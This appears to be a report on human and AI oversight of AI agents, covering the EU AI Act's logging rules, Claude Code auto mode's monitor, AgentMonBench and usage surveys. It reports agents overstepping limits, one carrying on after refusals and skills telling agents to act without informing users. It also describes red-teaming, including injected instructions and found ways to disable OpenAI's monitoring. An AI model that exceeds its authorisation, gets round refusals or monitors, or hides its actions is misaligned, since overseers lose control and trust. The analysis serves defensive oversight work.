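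Information on safety was even scarcer. The index has eight fields per agent for safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 were empty. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the products, so a company with empty fields may still keep good records that it doesn't publish. They asked every company to correct its entry, but only four gave substantive comments.

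### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

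An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act's separate duty of human oversight follows the same timetable.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but its entry for ordinary coding agents lists other duties instead. Many of the agents discussed so far would therefore have no logging duty under Article 12.

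Zhao objects that the article requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may fill in some of this detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

Six months may also be too short a retention period for detecting some harms. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds, interviews and hires staff for a company. Bias in its decisions might become visible only after the company has hired many people. By then, the company could lawfully have deleted the earliest logs, unless another law required it to keep them.

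### The costs of keeping records

A log detailed enough for an audit also records the user's life or business in detail. Chan and colleagues warn that if people delegate most of their activities to agents, governments or companies could use information about the agents to surveil those people. They suggest giving each party only the access it needs. A regulator tracking general trends could receive totals, while an investigator would have to justify a request for one person's records.

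The most useful log fields are often the most sensitive. Tool arguments and results can contain passwords, medical details or confidential documents, which anyone who steals the log can read. OpenTelemetry leaves out message content by default and warns that this content is likely to include personal data. Logging a file's hash instead of the file partly solves the problem. An auditor can then confirm which file the agent sent without reading it, but only if someone has kept a copy to compare.

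In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can erase encrypted content after a set period, log the erasure, and still have a checkable hash chain that reveals every deletion. This works because the hashes cover fingerprints of the content, not the content itself. After the erasure, an auditor can still prove that the agent sent an email and that someone approved it, but can no longer read the email.

Storage is a smaller problem. The second record that Dai and colleagues kept to check the agents' logs needed to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the logs themselves. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs, because two of the agents rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers saved each version.

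Disk space costs far less than people's time, so a company can log every action an agent takes and still have nobody who looks at the entries until something goes wrong. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen because they described the surrounding software in detail. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, two clearly showed a way to recover from a bad action, and only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge such an action. The paper argues that a trace can leave users to prove an error after it is too late to prevent it.

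It also recommends preparing different views of the same record for different readers. A developer may need every step and error message. If an agent cancels someone's booking, that person needs only the entry for the cancellation, the name of the organization responsible and a way to get the booking back.

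## Tests of AI systems that review agents' actions

Human reviewers have time to read only a small part of an agent's log. An AI monitor can check every action before it runs. How much of the review it can safely take over depends on how many harmful actions it allows and how many harmless ones it stops.

### What auto mode checks

In Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor answers permission prompts for the user. Interactive sessions now start in this mode, but according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), programs that run the agent without a chat window still start in manual mode.

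According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an action can take one of three routes:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to sub-agents.

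The monitor checks the action against more than twenty rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and interfering with other people's work. It assesses the action's effects, so if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the monitor assesses what the program would do. It also checks whether the user authorized the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorize deleting branches from a team's shared copy of the project.

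In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

Most blocks do not reach the user. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, it ends the run.

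### Why the monitor ignores the agent's reasons

The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the monitor to wrongly approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

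In Anthropic's comparison of what a monitor should read, the monitor needed the user's statement of intent but did better without the agent's. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overreaching actions than when it read only the user's messages and the tool calls. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

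Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally did best when they saw both an agent's reasoning and its actions. Those monitors looked for misbehaviour in test tasks, where the reasoning might openly describe a shortcut, whereas auto mode has to decide whether a user permitted an action. An overreaching agent is usually trying to help, so its reasoning is more likely to justify the action than to admit wrongdoing. Anthropic regards monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary, since actions can break a rule even when the agent hides its reasons, and reasoning can reveal a bad motive for an action that looks harmless.

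If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a monitor that ignores tool results cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

### How often auto mode is wrong

The monitor works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged and can let them through. Anthropic measured both stages on a version that ran on its Claude Sonnet 4.6.

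| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreach allowed (52 real actions) | Data theft allowed (1,000 simulated attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 100,000 harmless actions, the second stage would reduce the number mistakenly blocked from 8,500 to 400, but it would also let through about ten more of every 100 overreaching actions. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile, because many users would switch off a monitor that blocked one harmless action in twelve.

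The 17% figure represents about nine missed actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) did not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

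Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models, tried to find attacks that auto mode would miss. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes inserting failures of varying severity into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

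Those two figures cover both attacks that Apollo had shown Anthropic and attacks it had held back. On the held-back attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of this set, the new miss rate would be just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks. But Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the test, and a monitor can catch more attacks by blocking more actions overall. The attacks were also more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

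Another test shows that a monitor can easily get credit for stopping attacks that the agent would have resisted anyway. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with no monitor, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about Auto-review, the equivalent feature in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time under Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

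### Comparing flagged sessions

To see how auto mode performs in real work, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

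Harm that the user had not explicitly requested reached that level or above in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, which could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. In a hypothetical case, each mode has 10,000 sessions, 12 of which contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode might attract more flags because its sessions run longer and contain more actions. If manual mode attracted more flags instead, auto mode would look worse than it is. The total number of sessions and flags in each mode would show whether the modes differ in safety, but Anthropic's announcement does not include them.

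Users also chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes. Serious harm is easier to cause in such sessions, so manual approval could have the worse record even if reviewers were doing well.

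Random assignment would have spread the risky work evenly between the modes. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence that the monitor is better than people at blocking dangerous commands, because both were tested on the same commands.

### A test for decisions users should check

Auto mode probably wouldn't stop either error in the survey task. Dropping rows from a copy of a file can make the average wrong, but it doesn't leak or destroy anything. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitors can notice decisions of this kind. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, contains three sets of 100 software examples.

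**SpecGAP** usually removes four or five requirements from the document that describes a program. The code still follows them, and the monitor has to find the behaviour the document no longer mentions. In one example, the missing requirement covers how to score unanswered questions, a choice that can reverse a ranking of AI models.

**SilentSwap** leaves the document unchanged and changes five behaviours in the code without making any existing test fail. For instance, a program might accept answers with a similar meaning when the document requires an exact match.

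**FeedbackTrace** uses real SWE-chat sessions in which a developer later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor is given the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision. This test is the closest to a reviewer's task, but it leaves out decisions that developers never noticed. The task also reveals to the monitor that every session contains a decision the developer objected to.

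### How the evidence graph works

Sun and colleagues also built a method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, for organizing a long record before the monitor reads it. Applied to the survey task, it would work like this:

1. Software divides the record into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph the agent wrote is one piece, and so is each tool call with its result. Every piece keeps an identifier and its place in the record.
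2. The software groups the pieces that belong to one activity into a behaviour, which has a demand, an action and a response. The request to clean the data, the program that deleted repeated addresses, and the report "cleaned the data" would form one behaviour.
3. It groups behaviours by task and links the tasks, for example when one follows or refers to another.
4. It presents each task's behaviours in their original order and labels the latest task as current.
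5. The monitor reads this view, names the decision the user should check, and cites the identifiers of the supporting evidence.

When the input is program code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The links show which functions call other functions or supply data to them. The monitor picks files from a list ranked by relevance to the document. The software then returns the functions that match the document, along with the functions directly linked to them.

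Fixed rules build the graph without an AI model, so the graph cannot contain invented evidence, though it can leave evidence out. Unlike auto mode, it keeps the agent's explanations, but it places each one beside the relevant request and action so that a monitor can compare what the agent said with what it did.

### Results with and without the graph

The SpecGAP score is F1, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used, but SpecGAP counts a partial match with a removed requirement as half. A monitor that reports eight findings about five removed requirements, with three full matches and one partial match, scores 2 × 3.5 / (8 + 5), or 0.54. The SilentSwap score in the table measures how closely the lines of code the monitor cites overlap with the lines that changed. On FeedbackTrace, the monitor earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points for each decision, and the score is the average. Two AI models judged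 the matches on SpecGAP and FeedbackTrace, and Sun and colleagues averaged their verdicts.

Each cell shows the score without the graph, then with it, for five of the eight models tested.

| Monitor | SpecGAP F1 | SilentSwap location | FeedbackTrace decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
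| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |

The graph helped most with finding the altered code. It also helped several monitors identify the decision in FeedbackTrace, but the best score rose only from 0.513 to 0.518. Partial matches earn half a point, so the score is higher than the share of decisions fully identified. The published failure counts imply that GLM-5.3, the best monitor, fully identified 45 of the 100 decisions according to one judge and 34 according to the other.

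Long records made the task harder. Without the graph, three monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest. The graph raised the average for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

Better organization can help only to a limited extent, because most failures happened after the monitor had the evidence. Sun and colleagues audited the same three monitors and found that the relevant events were in view in every FeedbackTrace failure and in roughly three-quarters or more of the SpecGAP failures. In these cases, the monitor had processed the decision but failed to identify it as important. All eight models ran with reasoning turned off or set low, so more reasoning might improve the results.

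A smaller test included sessions with nothing to report. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the FeedbackTrace sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 16% of those that did not. Without the graph, the figures were 46% and 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84% even with the graph, so a user could learn almost nothing from its warnings. Each percentage comes from only 50 sessions.

Sun and colleagues also added the graph to a review routine for Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, an extra set of training examples seemed to improve a classifier. With the routine, Codex found that eight of the 80 examples came from the data used to check the result, and kept the original version. It delivered the contaminated version when it worked without the routine. They ran each condition only once, so these cases show how such a review can work, but not how often it would succeed.

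### Why dangerous commands are easier to catch

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the best monitors in AgentMonBench fully identified fewer than half of the questionable decisions. The tests are too different to compare the figures directly, but it makes sense that auto mode's figure is higher.

A monitor can usually recognize a destructive command from the command itself. Developers can list such actions in advance, and the same list works for nearly every user. For example, a monitor can detect that an agent is about to delete a folder without information about why anyone wanted it.

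No such list exists for questionable choices. Dropping rows with no wage is sensible if a few people skipped the question by accident, but misleading if low earners avoided it. To see the problem, the monitor has to connect the request, the program and the number of rows dropped. It also has to work out what the researcher wants the average for, because another researcher with the same file might want those rows removed.

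Auto mode's errors fit this explanation, since it tends to detect the danger but misjudge what the user wanted. A monitor can therefore take over much of the work of checking actions against rules, while the user still makes most of the judgements about purpose. This leaves people with the harder part of the job, as automation did in the industrial plants Bainbridge described.

### What false alarms cost

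Suppose an organization's agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 83 of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 500 false flags, and only about one flag in seven would be real. If every flag goes to a person and each takes two minutes to review, the false ones alone would take almost 17 hours, not counting the time requests wait in a queue.

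Auto mode avoids most of this work by sending blocked actions back to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. False alarms are likely to bunch together, because an agent whose harmless action the monitor has blocked may try something very similar. Three in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if false alarms were independent, in which case they would almost never happen.

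*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set a detector to flag 5% of calls. If the flags had been independent, they would have touched about 69% of the agents' runs. They touched 59% because they tended to bunch in the same runs, but a system that halted the agent at the first flag would still have stopped most runs. Even a low false-alarm rate per action can produce a high rate per session. At 0.5% per action, independent errors would affect about a quarter of sessions with 59 checked actions.

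The share of sessions with a denial is weak evidence that a monitor works without a count of how many denials were correct. Gusto's team found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and no harmful ones would also produce a denial in 10% of sessions if each had 26 checked actions.

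Teams can set a monitor's threshold based on how many false alarms reviewers have time to check. If reviewers can handle 100 false alarms per 100,000 actions, the false alarm rate must be 0.1% or lower. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends this kind of budget over a target for the share of flags that are real, because that share looks too high on benchmarks, which contain far more harm than ordinary use.

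Some monitors cannot meet a strict limit on false alarms. If a monitor rates actions from 1 to 10 and gives 0.5% of harmless actions a 10, even the highest threshold produces a 0.5% false-alarm rate. Reviewers can still read the alarms most likely to be real first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks alarms this way but does not change the monitor's decisions, so a ranking mistake does not release a harmful action.

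### Who checks the monitor

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system the company uses to monitor its internal agents. The first layer consists of probes that read a model's internal activity. The next three are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current traffic.

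*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination, at OpenAI, of an earlier version of the monitoring system. It was carried out by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, who had access to the company's code and the monitor's instructions. They estimated how much agent activity the system monitored, looked for ways an agent could disable it, and found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports their estimate that the system monitored roughly 75% to 94% of agent activity. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affect its live safeguards, but METR has not verified the fixes.

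An organization without such visitors might have people read a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed, but if the monitor is good, its mistakes will be too rare to find easily this way. If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful and the monitor misses 17, a random sample of 300 allowed actions has only about a 5% chance of including at least one of the 17. For a 95% chance, people would have to read about 17,500 actions, which would take 97 hours at 20 seconds each.

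*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing automated reviewers on a set that deliberately includes many defects. Comparing two reviewers with each other is no substitute for this test, because two that approve everything agree perfectly but catch no defects. If 2% of items are defective, an ordinary sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A set with 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items gives a steadier estimate, although the team must reweight the results to reflect ordinary use.

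Planted cases test only the kinds of harm that someone thought to include, so teams still need reports from users and outside attackers to find others. Tests should also check what happens after the monitor's verdict, because some reviews are only advisory and a system can log a rejection but run the action anyway.

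## What usage data, surveys and fieldwork show

Experiments measure how people respond to dangerous commands and flawed plans that researchers have prepared. Product data, surveys and fieldwork record how people oversee agents in their own work, where they can choose what to review or turn off approval prompts.

### Approvals and rejections in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and the second as a sign that they look at plans more closely. Both readings are plausible, but the rates alone don't establish either.

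Most prompts should be approved. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompts are for harmful actions. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those ten and approve 99.9%. Real users approve about 97%, and the roughly 300 prompts they refuse could include all ten harmful actions or none of them. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how many harmful actions a team catches.

The rate also leaves out every action that runs without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules seem to be very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow a program such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent writes. In addition, 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off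 or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

These settings are better evidence of a burden than the approval rate, because people had to take a deliberate step to stop the prompts. They are weaker evidence of recklessness, because some developers run agents in an isolated environment where a bad command can do little damage, and Anthropic does not say how many of the sessions without prompts ran in one.

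A user may reject a plan just to make a small change, without having found an error. In the Waypoint experiment, developers sent back 57% of the plans they saw in ordinary plan mode, yet agents that worked without any plan passed the same tests. The 39% figure shows that people take an active part in planning, but not how many of their changes prevent a mistake.

### How oversight changes with experience

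Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the interface that developers use to build their own agents. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

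The data fit this account, but other explanations are possible:

- Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt. Someone who has switched prompts off has to interrupt instead, so the extra interruptions may only replace refusals.
- Longer turns give people more time to interrupt. If experienced users set longer tasks, they could interrupt more often per turn without watching more closely.
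- The study covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

Users also interrupt agents for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from people who had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for these reasons in the same proportions, they correct the agent or add context in only about 3% of turns.

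Oversight seems to be less common on difficult work. Among agents that other developers built, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may also come from more experienced users. An AI model classified the tool calls, and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer reviews the work later.

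The same model classified 0.8% of actions as irreversible, which is still about 8,000 of the nearly one million tool calls in the sample.

Agents help decide when a person should look. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions can save a reviewer from searching for the agent's decisions, but only when the agent recognizes that it is making one. The agent in the survey task, for example, might ask about missing wages but not about shared addresses.

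Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The better results suggest that the agent needed less correction, although staff may also have become less attentive.

### What developers say they do

Usage data cannot show why someone approved an action or stopped reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about patterns from the interviews. The 107 respondents who had noticed permission requests, or were unsure whether they had, answered further questions and could select several ways of overseeing an agent.

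| Way of overseeing the agent | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result when it finishes | 52.3% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

Many people combine these methods or switch between them. About 70% said they gave the work more attention when it was important or risky, and 31.8% said they gave it less once an agent had proved reliable. Deadlines matter too. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a three-hour deadline.

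The six methods do not include reviewing a plan, but Salerno and colleagues cite earlier interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that developers also oversee agents by planning with them. A plan can also take the place of careful code review. One of the ten people interviewed for Waypoint barely reviewed code that the plan had already described, though ten interviews are too few to show how common this is.

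People do not always read an agent's reasoning either. Of the 115 respondents, 67.0% said they checked the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. Yet 42.1% of the 107 said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, so some must do both. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely turned a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Inspectable intent has no effect when nobody reads it, which is likely to happen in busy periods, when errors are easiest to miss.

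Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because people may not notice or admit the change. They also cite an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how developers said they reviewed code and how they actually did.

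Stated limits may also differ from the limits in people's settings. In the survey, 23.4% of respondents said they would never let an agent delete files, and 69.2% were less willing to allow it than other actions. But an agent with permission to run any Python program can delete files without asking, and 43% of Claude Code's command-line users had granted this kind of permission. The figures come from different groups of people, so they don't prove that anyone went against their own stated limit, but someone could easily do so by accident.

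Refusing an action can create more work. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, someone who stops an agent from reading a password file may also want it to avoid any method that needs the password.

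They also warn designers not to assume that repeated approval shows a preference. A tool that learns from past clicks could treat a tired user's approvals as a request to approve similar actions automatically.

The survey relied on volunteers, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to answer. It is therefore more useful for identifying the reasons people give for reducing review than for measuring how common each reason is among developers.

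### Skills that tell agents not to ask

Even when a user sets limits in advance, the agent may also follow instructions that someone else wrote. Many agents load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for a particular kind of task. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub projects for lines that loosen oversight, such as instructions to proceed without asking, bypass a check or keep working when the agent would otherwise stop.

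"Push without confirmation" loosens oversight in a list of steps but tightens it under the heading "Never", so searching for suspicious phrases is not enough to identify instructions that loosen oversight. Sanko and Tian used 36 search patterns to find passages that might concern oversight, labelled 2,097 of them by hand, and trained a classifier to label the rest.

About 88,000 skills, or one in seventeen, contained at least one line that loosened oversight. Almost three times as many (16.9%) contained a line that tightened it. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally, as opposed to only during automated tests or after the user had given permission. The most common types were:

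- **Permission flags (33.9%)**, which are options that make a command skip its own questions or checks.
- **Skipped confirmation (27.4%)**, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user.
- **Instructions not to stop (16.0%)**, such as telling the agent to continue until every task is done.

The count of 88,000 is an estimate. In a test on 400 passages, the classifier found 61% of the loosening lines, and 70% of the lines it flagged were correctly flagged. Sanko and Tian therefore think the true number is more likely higher than lower.

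Lines that loosened oversight were more common in skills where mistakes could do more damage. Skills that ran shell code, installed software or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing such a line, after adjusting for how much each skill said about oversight. These skills did not have more lines that tightened oversight to offset this.

Some lines in skills affect what a reviewer learns afterwards. Among the most widely copied passages, the most common kind of loosening was an instruction to act without informing the user, such as saving changes without announcing each one. An agent that follows such an instruction may give an incomplete account of its work.

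Sanko and Tian compared edited copies of skills with the earliest version and found that 93.4% had the same instructions about oversight. Among families of similar skills with lines that loosen oversight, 2.4% accounted for half of all copies with such a line. Correcting a small number of popular skills could therefore do more than asking every user to inspect what they install. Existing security scanners would not help much, because they look mainly for malicious content. The better of the two scanners Sanko and Tian tested found 46% of the loosening lines, and most of its flags were wrong.

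The study counts instructions rather than unsupervised actions. Many of the skills may never be used, an agent may ignore an instruction, and the surrounding software may still ask for permission. The instructions are also not necessarily careless, since an automated test cannot wait for someone to answer a prompt. The risk arises when a person installs a skill for publishing software and, without noticing, also accepts its author's decision about when the agent should ask for permission.

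### Time spent managing agents

Anthropic has also studied how agents have changed its own employees' work. In August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026). They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

The study measures "meta-work", the work of managing agents. This covers building management tools, writing standing instructions, designing monitoring dashboards and arranging for agents to review each other. According to a Chinese news account, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, meta-work rose from about 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

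These percentages are shares of sessions, not of employees' working time. If an employee went from 50 sessions a week to 100, a rise from 10% to 22% would mean going from 5 sessions spent managing agents to 22. The time spent managing agents could have grown by more or less than that, depending on how long each session lasted.

The measure is also an imperfect guide to the oversight burden. An hour that an employee spends checking a report in an ordinary session would probably add nothing to it. Building a good dashboard counts as meta-work now but may save several people time later.

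A second estimate, from Hochstein, shows how long employees in each department would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer would need more than ten working weeks to read one week of agent output, so most of it must go unread. This overstates the necessary work, because much of the output needs no review. But the estimate covers only reading, and finding a guessed price or a missing requirement would take longer.

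*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. This figure measures how long agents were idle, which doesn't show how busy people were. An agent that works for three minutes and then waits twelve for an answer fits the figure whether the person was reading its output, dealing with other agents or away from the desk. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

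Employees' own descriptions are clearer evidence of strain. One told the researchers about "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". An engineer complained that agents present trivial and serious requests with equal urgency, and compared them to children who want a juice box opened as badly as they want help with a bleeding finger. The engineer has to look at each request to find out which can wait. Hochstein relates this to the long-standing idea in safety research that automation changes people's work more than it reduces it. Some Anthropic employees have responded by building an agent that sorts requests from other agents.

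Anthropic is an unusual employer because it sells the agents its staff use, and one employee described "eternal pressure" to work quickly and use Claude for everything. Its staff may be an early example of what other companies will face, or they may run more agents than most companies would find worthwhile. Heavy use now extends beyond Anthropic. In another study, the company says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, though it is unclear how much of that time they spend supervising it.

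### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Fieldwork can reveal what reviewers need to know to use their time well. The computational biology team that Passi and Singh observed builds tests of whether agents can do ordinary laboratory work by methods that scientists would accept. In the test of fruit fly speeds, the agent's answer passed although it had used one fly to represent the group. The case illustrates the four components that Passi and Singh consider necessary for effective oversight:

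- **Knowledge** of how the system can fail and what the task requires. A reviewer had to know how the laboratory averages the speeds.
- **Observation** of the agent's steps as well as its answer. The output file looked tidy and gave no sign of the shortcut.
- **Control** over how the agent works, such as requiring a method or limiting the data it can use.
- **Intervention** in time to correct the work before someone relies on it.

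Another task shows how little an error may change the display. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). It had to calculate the leg's speed from its position in each video frame, smooth out the noise and apply a cutoff. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to match them with a separate record of when the fly walked.

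Ryo, the project's lead researcher, first looked at a plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, something is wrong with the data, and someone who knows how flies walk can see it in seconds.

That check would not reveal an error in how the agent numbered the frames. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame. The program still runs without an error, and the plot looks plausible. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to think of comparing the numbering in the two files.

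Passi and Singh argue that displays should direct attention to a few signs that matter for the method, as the leg plot did, rather than try to show everything. Their examples support this, but they also show why a general-purpose product would struggle to choose the signs. The leg plot is useful because a biologist picked it for this task.

The team also had advantages that most reviewers lack. It had written the tasks, specified what a correct answer looked like and examined the agents' work after each run. A researcher using an agent on new data doesn't know what answer to expect, and may have no reason to recheck a result that seems right. The fieldwork shows how experts discovered particular errors, but it comes from one laboratory and doesn't measure how often they missed others.

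### Errors that nobody notices

The same gap affects attempts to measure quality from company records. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's researchers compared code written by agents with code employees wrote by hand, matching it by employee, month and part of the codebase to remove many differences between people and projects. They found no statistically significant difference in how often someone deleted or reverted the code within 90 days.

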